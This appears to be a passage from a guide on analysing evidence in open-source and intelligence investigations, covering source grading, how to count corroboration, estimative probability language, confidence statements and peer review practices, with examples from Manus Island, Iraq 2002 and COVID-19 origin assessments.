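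The evidence for the date is weaker, since a reverse image search finds only copies that the search company has indexed. The team tried to strengthen it by identifying a mobile phone on a table in one video. The phone looked like a Samsung J7, which went on sale in April 2016. A firm identification would have ruled out earlier filming, but the video could still have been filmed at any time in the year before the shooting. The resolution was too low to be sure, so Amnesty left the phone out of its report.

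After Amnesty published on 15 May, Yapu said that some shots had gone through the compound and that some bullets had penetrated the walls. He had been defending the authorities, and a statement against the interest of the side someone is defending is normally more believable. His statement adds independent evidence to Amnesty's if the police had inspected the walls, but not if he was simply accepting Amnesty's findings.

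Dubberley credits the research with changing the official story, and the order of events fits that. Verhaert based her article, *Amnesty International's Digital Verification Corps*, on an interview with Dubberley, so her statement that the commissioner changed his position when faced with the verified evidence does not independently corroborate Dubberley's account. Verhaert writes that Yapu originally denied that the shooting took place at all, while Dubberley quotes him as saying that soldiers fired in the air. The quotation is the better evidence, and it makes the change in Yapu's account smaller than Verhaert suggests.

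### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence services have a shorthand for some of these judgements. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed a code of one letter and one number, which NATO later adopted. The letter grades the source and the number grades the content of the report. These are the labels from the American version of the 1970s:

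| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

NATO now calls the second scale credibility. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the system's use in human intelligence, where officers weigh what informants tell them. A NATO text from 2003, which Dragos reproduces in a forum post, describes an A source as tried and trusted, and a B source as one that has past successes but is still in some doubt. Someone who has never supplied information before gets an F, however good their view of the event, rather than the E given to sources with a bad record.

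The two grades are supposed to be separate judgements, so an improbable story from a trusted informant is graded A5, and a story from a known liar that others confirm is graded E1. Officers don't often seem to judge them separately. In a US Army field exercise in the 1960s, 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. The captains took a series of written tests and repeated most of them two weeks later. In one test, a report was missing one of its two grades, and the captains estimated the chance that the missing grade was a 1, a 2 and so on. Only 10 answered as if the two grades were unrelated. The others expected a B source to come with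 a 2 and a C source with a 3. When Samet asked them directly, 24 said they could not truly judge reliability and accuracy independently.

In another test, the captains read two reports, each warning of an attack on a different camp, and had to choose the more likely one. One report always had the better source grade and the other the better content grade. The captains followed the content grade in 72% of their choices in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave a C1 report an 87% chance of being true and an A3 report a 74% chance. They also disagreed widely about individual labels. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance of being true, and another took it to mean 80%.

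The matching pairs do not prove that officers confuse the two scales. The army manual defined reliability by how often a source's earlier reports had turned out to be true, so more reliable sources should send truer reports on average, and an officer who graded the two scales separately would still produce many matching pairs. The 74% is harder to explain this way. Irwin and Mandel, two researchers who have criticised the vague criteria for the grades, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice because it recommends the information without sounding overconfident.

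Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same report twice were less consistent when its grades conflicted, as in A5. Later experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public failed to support this, and suggested that the earlier result came from how the researchers had scored the answers. The 74 analysts were confused in a different way. They rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information but called the A5 information more trustworthy, although the question was about the information and not its source.

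A more serious weakness is that the code does not record which sources corroborate a report. Grade 1 means only that other sources confirm it. Samet himself asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. The 2003 NATO definition requires the confirmation to come from a different source than the existing information. That deals with simple copying, but two different informants can still have the same paymaster. Anyone who receives a "1" has to trust that the officer who assigned it checked whether the sources were independent.

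### What a second report adds

A second report adds no support for a claim if it merely repeats the first. If an investigator initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, the odds are 1 to 1. A report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, equally strong report whose chances of error are separate from the first's multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second writer merely repeated the first, then once the first report existed, the second would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 80%.

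Two sources are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one made a mistake doesn't change how likely the other is to have made one. Independent sources may still agree all the time. Two honest witnesses to an explosion, for example, agree because there was an explosion.

Investigators often suspect copying but cannot confirm it. Suppose each source, working alone, would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the second source copied the first. Given the first report, the second had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim was true, halfway between 100% for a copy and 80% for an independent report. If the claim was false, the chance was 60%, halfway between 100% and 20%. The second report is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and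 it raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, or from 80% to 86%. This is less than half of what the second report would have added if it were known to be independent.

### Several estimates with a common error

Many findings about data centres are quantities, such as a site's electrical power. An analyst with half a dozen estimates of that power, as with Stargate Abilene in Texas, might average them in the hope that their errors cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how much the errors have in common.

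Suppose there are n estimates, each with a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two of the errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. The typical error of the average is then:

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If six estimates are each typically off by 100 megawatts and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 41 megawatts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 76 megawatts. It is then about as accurate as an average of 1.7 independent estimates.

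More estimates would hardly help. One can think of a correlation of 0.5 as meaning that half of the error, measured as variance (the square of s), comes from something all the estimates share, such as an assumption about how much power the cooling uses. Averaging removes only the other half. Even with a thousand estimates, the error would stay near 71 megawatts, so the analyst would do better to find one estimate that avoids the shared assumption.

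Shared errors also make estimates look more accurate than they are, because they push the estimates in the same direction and so keep them close together. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical spread of the estimates is only about 71% of what it would be with independent errors. A reader who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore trust the estimates more as their errors become more correlated, even though the agreement is then weaker evidence.

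The correlation r is hard to choose because an analyst rarely has enough past estimates with known right answers to measure it. The analyst can still list what the estimates share, calculate the error for a low and a high correlation, and publish both results. If the two results lead to different conclusions, readers will know that the finding depends on how independent the estimates are.

### Iraq, 2002

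In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had biological weapons. An informant code-named Curveball had said he had worked as a chemical engineer supporting an Iraqi biological weapons programme. He had fabricated his claims, which became a significant part of the evidence behind the 2003 invasion. In 2005, a presidential commission on the failure found that nearly all the agencies' information about supposed mobile weapons plants had come from him.

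An informant like this can produce any number of reports, each with new details and its own reference number. By the earlier calculation, an analyst who treated ten of them as independent would go from even odds to more than a million to one. The correct odds would still be 4 to 1 at best, and lower if nobody had been able to check the informant's past reports. Consistency between the reports would mostly show that he remembered what he had said before.

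The Senate intelligence committee's 2004 investigation of the estimate criticised a related mistake that it called layering, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the doubts about them. Suppose one team judges it 80% likely that a factory could make a biological agent. A second team takes this as settled and judges it 80% likely that the factory is making the agent. A third takes that as settled and judges it 80% likely that some of the agent is in weapons. Each team may think its own conclusion is 80% likely, but the chance that all three are right is only about 51%.

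Layering resembles circular reporting, except that the repeated claim comes from the analysts' own earlier work. It is also harder to notice because the last assessment may contain nothing copied or false, so a reader has to go back through the chain to find where "probably" was dropped. The same could happen to the Horinger estimate. Someone might use Epoch AI's 81,000 H100-equivalents in a national total, and someone else might use that total to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. The final figure would still depend on the uncertain 76% occupancy rate, but few readers would think to check for it.

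### What to write down

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley require reports to describe the underlying sources and their quality, to include information that could clear a suspect, and to identify gaps that might affect the findings. For corroboration, that comes down to four entries for each important claim. Dubberley's account has enough detail to fill them in for Manus Island:

| Entry | Claim: the images show the Manus Island centre on 14 April 2017 |
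|---|---|
| Origin | Refugees inside the centre; some images had already been on Australian news or social media |
| Shared dependencies | The people filming were in the same camp and had a common interest; the comparison pictures came from politicians, the press and a satellite, and predate the shooting |
| Contrary evidence | None for the place; the commissioner's first statement disputed where the soldiers aimed |
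| Sought but not found | Copies from before 15 April; a firm identification of the phone |

People skip the second entry most often because it requires them to argue against their own evidence. It should state specifically what two sources share and which step that affects. A checker can use "Both captions take the date from the same news alert" but not "sources may not be fully independent".

The last entry needs a note on how good the search was. Failing to find an earlier copy of a photograph is some evidence that none exists if the search covered the places where one would probably be, but very weak evidence if people mostly shared such pictures in private groups. The unidentified phone belongs here too. Amnesty was right to leave it out of the published report, where it would have looked like evidence, but recording it in the file lets the next investigator know that a sharper copy of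 that video would be worth looking for.

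## Stating likelihood and confidence

After assessing how well the sources support a claim, an investigator has to convey that assessment to readers, who may interpret the same word differently. In "The building is probably operational", one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. Intelligence services try to prevent this with estimative language, a set of fixed terms for likelihood that each stand for a range of probabilities. They state confidence separately. War crimes investigators often state neither on a fixed scale, partly because a judge may later decide how much weight to give their evidence.

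### Two scales for the same words

ODNI gives American analysts two interchangeable sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them to use only one. Analysts who mix them must note that the paired terms mean the same thing. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
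|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote | Above 0% to 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable | 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 40% to just under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–90% | Highly likely |
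| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain |

The American bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so no term covers a 77% chance or an exactly even one. The gaps presumably save analysts from arguing over whether 77% is "likely" or "highly likely", but an analyst who thinks the chance is 77% has to round it. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) allows other wording as long as the analyst explains what it means.

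A 42% chance is "unlikely" in US intelligence reports and a "realistic possibility" in British ones, so allies who read each other's reports could think they disagree when their estimates are the same.

Neither scale seems to have changed recently. ODNI has amended its directive since 2015, but the amendments concern its ombuds and annual training. The text available in May 2025 had the same seven bands. The UK government published its guidance in March 2025 and had listed no update by June 2026. It says Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original Yardstick in the early 2000s.

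British analysts use words to express likelihood because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The UK government chose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. It also warns analysts against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", in which "might" could mean almost anything.

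### How people read the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from an IPCC report to more than 10,000 members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probability each sentence expressed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Participants tended to give "very likely", which the IPCC defined as more than 90%, a lower probability than that, and "very unlikely" a higher one than intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers moved closer to the IPCC's definitions and participants distinguished better between the terms.

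Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of the American scale in *Verbal Probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 people. Some participants saw the range in brackets after the term. Others could click to open the full table or hover over the term to see its range, and a control group had no guide. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, an average of 66% of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 32% in the control group.

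When an agency defines its terms in a box at the front of a report, the box is closer to the clickable table than to the brackets. Printing "very likely (80–95%)" adds a few characters each time, but about a third of interpretations still fell outside the range when it was printed beside the term. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better.

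Even a reader who understands "likely" loses some information, because the word covers everything from 55% to 80%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which people predicted geopolitical events in exact percentages. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal scales, including the one American analysts use, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future.

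Forecasts lose accuracy when readers have to guess the number behind a word such as "likely". The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events that a forecaster puts at 78% do happen 78% of the time, those forecasts score 0.172 on average (0.78 × 0.22). A reader who is told only "likely" might assume the middle of the band, 67.5%. That adds the square of the difference, about 0.011, and makes the average score roughly 6% worse. For forecasts of 60%, the same assumption makes the score only about 2% worse.

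These losses are small on any one forecast, but they can matter a great deal if a decision depends on a point inside the band. A minister who would act at 75% but not at 60% cannot tell from "likely" whether to act. The same problem arises when the forecast is the chance that a data centre exceeds an agreed limit.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events they put at, say, 70% happened about 70% of the time. This is the best evidence on the usual objection to exact figures, which is that analysts cannot judge likelihood finely enough for such figures to mean much.

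When the Canadian analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. Events they thought probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought improbable happened less often. This excess caution was greater for hard questions and for those that mattered more to policy. Even so, the analysts gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%. A simple statistical adjustment removed much of the error.

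This supports using numbers for forecasts, which eventually prove right or wrong. It is weaker support for using them in findings such as "Building 5 was operational in August", because the operator may never reveal whether it was, and nobody can calibrate an analyst without outcomes to compare with their judgements.

### A sentence of its own

ODNI is less exact about confidence, which may rest on the analyst's understanding of the topic as well as on the evidence and reasoning. If analysts state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that Building 5 is very likely operational" breaks this rule. The analyst should instead write "Building 5 is very likely operational. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it rests on a single image."

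The rule grew out of senior officials' complaints about confusing statements in assessments, according to a National Intelligence University research paper that ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate likelihood from confidence in the President's Daily Brief and in the work of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. ODNI extended the rule to everyone in 2015. Reviewers grade reports against it and the other standards, but van Gelder, whose research group tested the grading scheme, describes poor agreement between people who grade alone.

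The UK government also separates likelihood from confidence, and says more about how analysts should reach a confidence rating. They use an evaluation tool with three categories to rate their confidence High, Moderate or Low. "Information Base" covers the sources, "Analytical Rigour" covers how the analysts examined them, and "Complexity and Volatility" covers the subject itself, including how quickly it is changing. A finding about last year's rocket in Kharkiv should rate well on volatility because the event is over. A finding about a half-built data centre would rate worse, even with excellent pictures, because the site is still changing.

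A short statement accompanies the rating, explaining what uncertainty remains, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. PHIA also asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, opportunities to collect information that would change how uncertain they are. These opportunities may be more useful than the rating to an official with a budget for satellite imagery.

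### What "moderate confidence" means

The obvious objection to the American confidence levels is that nobody has defined them properly. The first version of the directive, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. According to the paper that ODNI released, which uses information up to April 2019, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. One agency could therefore assign "moderate" confidence and another "low" on the same evidence. The paper also reports an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate".

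"Confidence" had meant several things before then. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts often used it to describe the margin of error around a number, such as an estimate of Soviet production. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with a percentage for likelihood and a letter for confidence in the source material, then dropped the idea. In 1984, during a dispute over Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee matched likelihood words with ranges of probability in a table it mislabeled a "Confidence Level Table". The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them.

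A deeper difficulty is that good evidence affects both likelihood and confidence. The researchers illustrate this with Sylvania and Freedonia, the quarrelling countries in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence, because evidence that poor can't justify near certainty.

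The researchers give the agencies four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. They doubt that better guidance alone would work, because it assumes that the concept is sound, and they suspect it isn't. ODNI's 2015 rule about separate sentences had not ended the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, suggest dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how far new information could move the judgement. The third is the most useful to someone deciding whether to act now or wait.

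Two analysts might each think there is an 85% chance that Building 5 is operational. An infrared image, which could show heat coming from the building, will be available in two weeks. The first analyst has only the picture of the fans. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the new image will show heat, in which case she would raise her estimate to 95%. If the building looked cold, she would lower it to 45%. The second analyst already has several infrared images, all showing heat. His remaining doubt is whether the heat comes from working servers or from equipment tests, and another image would do little to settle that. He would move to 86% if the new image showed heat and to 81% if it didn't.

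A government relying on the first analyst should wait for the image if it has time. If it is relying on the second, it would learn very little from the image and might do better to look for a power contract. The phrase "moderate confidence" would not convey this difference.

This definition of confidence also explains what is wrong with the second sentence about Sylvania. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. The first analyst passes this test, since 80% of 95 plus 20% of 45 is 85. But if an analyst is 97% sure of an invasion and sees a 10% chance that tomorrow's reports will bring her down to 50%, her average can be at most 95%, even if the reports would otherwise make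 her completely certain. So she cannot consistently be 97% sure and also think that new evidence could easily make her much less sure. A probability of 60% has much more room to move either way, which is why low confidence is compatible with "probably" but not with "almost certainly".

This method is harder than choosing one of three words, because analysts have to imagine specific evidence and commit to how they would respond to it. They can also do this only for evidence they think of, and the Iraq estimate went wrong partly because analysts did not take seriously enough the possibility that their main informant was lying.

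### The origin of COVID-19

The American agencies' judgements on the origin of COVID-19 show how easily readers confuse the two scales. In a declassified summary from August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. The FBI judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory-associated incident. Other agencies could not decide. By 2023 the Department of Energy had also come to favour a laboratory incident, with low confidence. The CIA remained undecided until January 2025, when it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible.

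The CIA considers a laboratory accident the more probable of the two explanations, with "low confidence". That phrase describes the evidence for the judgement, but somebody who sees it in a headline may think that the agency considers an accident improbable. Reporting without the qualification that the CIA has concluded that the virus came from a laboratory is the opposite mistake. "More likely than" could mean 51% against 49%, or 80% against 20%, and the CIA gave no range in its statement.

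Comparisons between agencies are also risky. The FBI's moderate confidence means only that it thinks its own judgement is better founded, not that it thinks a laboratory origin is more probable than the CIA does. The agencies share much of the same intelligence, so a reader cannot count them as independent sources. The CIA's change of position added no new facts. Officials told reporters that it came from a fresh look at existing information.

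These mistakes were easier to make because both the 2021 summary and the CIA's statement put the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence, which ODNI tells analysts not to do. The rule may not strictly have applied to the CIA, which was talking to the press. But the public needs the separation more than officials do, because officials can ask the analyst what a sentence meant.

The most useful part of the 2021 summary, its account of the missing information, received less attention. The agencies said they lacked clinical samples and a full picture of the earliest cases. They thought they would be unable to give a firmer answer without new information, such as evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had been handling the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Readers can see from this what information could change the judgement and who might have it.

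### Findings meant for a court

In the Justice and Accountability Unit's manual, Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network state that they will not attach "formal confidence gradings or degrees of likelihood" to any finding. Investigators should instead write that something "appears to be" the case, or that the evidence "suggests", "indicates" or "strongly indicates" it.

Investigators should also avoid sounding unsure when they have grounds for certainty. If someone posted a video on 12 March, the event "must have taken place on or before 12 March". This assumes that the posting date is in the right time zone. The manual's style guide notes that Telegram displays times in the time zone of the reader's device. A video posted in Kharkiv at half past midnight on 12 March would therefore be dated 11 March for an investigator in London. The investigator would be wrong to write that the event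 "must" have taken place on or before 11 March, because it could have happened after midnight in Kharkiv.

Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network do not directly explain the refusal, but their legal briefing suggests several reasons. Investigators are not giving expert opinion at this stage and need not reach a view on anything. Prosecutors find neutral language more useful. An investigator may also have to defend every word under cross-examination. If they wrote "80% likely", they could be asked how they calculated a figure that is often an honest guess. A defence lawyer could then point out that the prosecution's own investigator saw a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

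A judge or jury also has to decide what all the evidence proves together. An investigator who puts a video at 80% may not know about the intercepted call or the soldier's confession that will be presented with it at trial, so the number could be a distraction.

Even so, the Unit's phrases still express likelihood. "Strongly indicates" plainly means something more probable than "indicates", but neither phrase is defined, so readers are in the same position as Wintle's control group. One investigator may write "suggests" where another would write "indicates", and a reviewer has no agreed meaning to check them against. The phrases also mix likelihood with confidence. "The video suggests a rocket attack" might mean that an attack is only fairly probable, or that it is very probable but the video is poor evidence for it.

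Elsewhere, the manual has firmer rules about how much evidence is enough. In the database, investigators may record a military presence near an attack if the answer is "yes or maybe", and a credible claim is enough for "maybe". They may name the military unit responsible only if they have a concrete link and explain it. It makes sense to require much more evidence for naming a unit, because a mistake could harm innocent people, while wrongly noting a possible military target mostly means that somebody has to check it.

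Courts apply the same idea through standards of proof, which rise as the consequences become more serious. At the International Criminal Court, judges can issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime. To send the case to trial, they need "substantial grounds to believe" it, and to convict, they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In English civil cases, the claimant usually needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not.

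UN fact-finding missions usually apply the "reasonable grounds" standard. The mission on Myanmar considered this standard met when it had enough reliable information, consistent with other material, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably conclude that something had happened. That definition includes both likelihood and the quality of the evidence, and the mission did not give it a percentage.

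A finding on "reasonable grounds" can leave room for another reasonable explanation, so it does not mean near certainty. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court left genocide out of an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeals judges ruled in 2010 that this test was too demanding for an arrest warrant, which requires only reasonable grounds, and the court later issued a second warrant that included genocide.

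Unlike an estimate, a standard of proof shows only that a claim has passed a threshold, not by how much. A commission could use the same phrase for a massacre confirmed by dozens of witnesses and for one that barely met the standard. It may also leave out claims that fall slightly short, even though a government trying to prevent the next attack would want to know about them.

The Berkeley Protocol, published by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, calls for written reports to draw conclusions, estimates and predictions from the evidence. Investigators must mark their own judgement or opinion as such and note caveats alongside their interpretations. The chapters on investigation and reporting provide no scale for likelihood or confidence, so investigators have to disclose uncertainty but can choose how to express it.

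Amnesty International in effect applied a threshold when it left the unidentified phone out of its Manus Island report. An intelligence analyst would more likely have included it with a caveat.

The Unit could have had some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping to neutral language in the report and recording a probability range in its research notes. A reviewer could then have seen when two people meant different things by "indicates". The defence might obtain those notes, just as it might obtain the emails in which investigators discuss how sure they are.

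### One finding in several styles

Take an analyst who thinks there is an 85% chance that Building 5 at Horinger was operational in August 2026. That figure and all the wording below are invented. An American analyst might write:

> Building 5 is very likely operational. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it rests on a single image and on our assumption that operators run cooling fans mainly when there are servers to cool.

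A British version would use a different word for the same probability and suggest what to do next:

> It is highly likely that Building 5 is operational. Analytical confidence is Moderate. We have one recent image, and the site is changing quickly. An infrared image would increase our confidence.

The Unit's style keeps closer to what the analyst saw:

> A satellite image from August 2026 shows coloured smears on some of the cooling fans. The smears strongly indicate that the fans were turning and suggest that Building 5 was operational.

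A UN fact-finding mission would state only whether the claim met its standard:

> There are reasonable grounds to believe that Building 5 was operational in August 2026.

The Unit's version is the easiest to check against the picture, because it separates the smears from what they might mean. But a reader could take "suggests" to mean anything from 55% to 90%. The UN version would be the same if the analyst's estimate rose to 99%. The American and British versions convey the probability better, though only to readers who know the scales. Neither indicates how far the estimate might move.

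For a reader with a motive to disagree, the analyst could combine the most useful parts:

> Coloured smears show that some cooling fans were turning in August 2026. We think it very likely (80–95%; our best estimate is 85%) that Building 5 was operational. This assumes the operator was not just testing the equipment. If an infrared image showed heat from the building, we would raise our estimate to about 95%. If the building looked cold, we would lower it to about 45%.

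The last two sentences make the estimate easier to test, because a government that disputes the 85% can obtain its own infrared image. They work only if the analyst writes them before seeing the image, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a cold building was idle that day.

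## Reviewing a finding before it is released

An assumption that an analyst doesn't notice can make a finding wrong, so most organisations ask somebody else to check it before release. But "reviewed by a colleague" might mean that the colleague spent two days trying to find the same building from scratch, or that they only corrected the spelling. The value of a review depends on who does it, whether they repeat the work, whether they already know the original analyst's answer, whether they can stop the release, and what happens to their objections.

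### Who reviews

The Justice and Accountability Unit assigned a fairly large share of its investigators to review. Of the ten in its manual, one led the team, six carried out investigations and three reviewed them. To guard against bias, Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network also had the team leader and the lawyers review investigations separately. The investigators in turn reviewed the entries that the lawyers created in the Unit's database.

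Different reviewers notice different mistakes. A lawyer is more likely to see that a report calls a dead man a civilian when nobody knows whether he was fighting. Another investigator is more likely to see that the roof in the photograph belongs to the building next door.

The outside lawyers reviewed only the Unit's methodology, not any finding. The manual lists four of them, but Bellingcat says there were six. They had worked in prosecution, defence and academia, and defence lawyers are well placed to say how a method might be attacked. One of the four, Alexa Koenig, helped to lead the Berkeley centre that co-wrote the Berkeley Protocol, so she was an expert reviewer but not an especially independent judge of whether the manual complied with it. The Unit also amended the text after the panel had seen it.

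Bellingcat's journalists rely more on one another. According to Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices*, fellow researchers fact-check and review a story before it goes to an editor. A lawyer sees it only if the researcher tells the editors that something in it needs legal advice. This saves money, but a researcher who doesn't realise that a sentence is risky won't flag it. Researchers must also tell editors early if they have used generative AI in an investigation, and a staff member must verify the results.

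Amnesty International's student verifiers pass their results to staff, who use them in its reports. The decision to leave the blurred phone out of the Manus Island report shows why a second stage of review is useful. A student who has spent an afternoon identifying a phone will want to use it, and a reviewer who didn't do that work can more easily ask whether the phone proves anything.

The Berkeley Protocol, published by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, says surprisingly little about review. It states that peer review and testing several hypotheses often make an investigation more accurate, because both reduce the chance of biased selection and interpretation. It recommends peer review of the data, the analysis and the findings, where circumstances and confidentiality allow, but only in a footnote. The chapters on principles, investigation and reporting don't specify who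 should review or what the reviewer should do, so an organisation could follow the advice by asking one friendly colleague to read the final draft.

### Reading the work or repeating it

A reviewer who only reads the report can find gaps in its argument, but will miss mistakes that can only be seen by checking the source material, such as a video. Repeating the work takes longer but catches more mistakes.

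George Katz, an investigator at the Unit, described how it reviewed findings for its public map of harm to civilians in Ukraine in an interview with Ellena, in *Integrating OSINT into Justice Processes*. Vetted volunteers worked out where and, if possible, when a video was filmed, and looked for signs of manipulation. Members of the Unit then checked their findings and put the confirmed ones on the map. Katz said that fabricated material was fairly rare, but that people regularly reposted old images as new ones.

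The map still had a lower level of verification than the Unit's full investigations. GLAN and Bellingcat's *Ukraine* describes the map's contents as "partially" verified, whereas the full investigations entered the Unit's main database only after extensive review. It is sensible to review more thoroughly when the consequences are more serious, as long as readers can tell which level of verification applies.

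Katz explained that Ukrainian courts could not rely on the Unit's assessment alone, so prosecutors and investigators in Ukraine repeated the Unit's investigations themselves. This takes a lot of work, but it gives the court a second result from people outside the Unit.

The manual's chapter on verification doesn't specify which steps a reviewing investigator should repeat. Few organisations could repeat them all, so it makes sense to start with those that would change the conclusion most if they were wrong. For the Horinger estimate, a reviewer with one free afternoon would probably learn more by tracing the 76% occupancy rate to its source than by re-examining the fans.

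### Seeing the first answer

A reviewer who knows what the first investigator concluded may see the evidence differently. The best evidence for this comes from fingerprint examiners, who, like open-source investigators, compare images and decide whether they match.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The experts didn't know this. The researchers told them the prints were the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched, in a notorious error, after the Madrid train bombings. Only one expert called the prints a match again. Three said they came from different people, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but they were all experienced.

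A much larger study suggests that a reviewer can catch most errors without that information. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners matched prints from different people, while 85% ruled out at least one true match. The researchers then compared different examiners' decisions on the same pairs and found that a second, independent examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

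A hypothetical example shows why independence helps. Suppose two investigators each place 10 videos out of 100 in the wrong street, their mistakes are unrelated, and they never choose the same wrong street. If they work separately, both will place 81 videos correctly and they will disagree on the other 19, which can then be checked again. But if the second investigator sees the first one's answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, five mistakes will get through with no disagreement to reveal them.

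A manager can also use the disagreements to estimate roughly how error-prone the work is, for example if two people who work separately differ on 19 videos out of 100. If a reviewer instead sees the first answers and approves 95 of them, that figure is much less informative, because it depends on both the quality of the work and the reviewer's willingness to object.

Blind review is not always worth the time. Finding an unknown street in Kharkiv may take days, while checking a proposed street against a satellite image may take minutes. For geolocation, it is often enough to give the reviewer the proposed location and ask them to look for features that don't fit. Blind review is more valuable for judgements, such as whether a coloured smear shows a moving blade or whether turning fans show working servers, because the reviewer has less firm evidence to check against if the first analyst sounds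 confident.

As a compromise that takes little extra work, the reviewer can look at the image and write down an answer before reading the first analyst's. Amnesty could easily go further by sending the same video to students at two of its partner universities without telling either group what the other had found.

### Who can stop a release

Bellingcat's editorial policy is not to publish an article that falls below its standards. Editors and reviewers raise questions before publication, but the policy is less clear about who decides whether an article meets those standards, and it doesn't cover what happens if a reviewer remains unconvinced and the editor is satisfied.

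Research at the Unit had to pass review before it reached the database that prosecutors could use, but the Unit's forms recorded little about that review. The database had fields for the investigator responsible and the stage of the investigation. Neither the database nor the final report template had a place for the reviewer or their objections. Comments in old drafts might have survived, but a prosecutor would have had to search for them.

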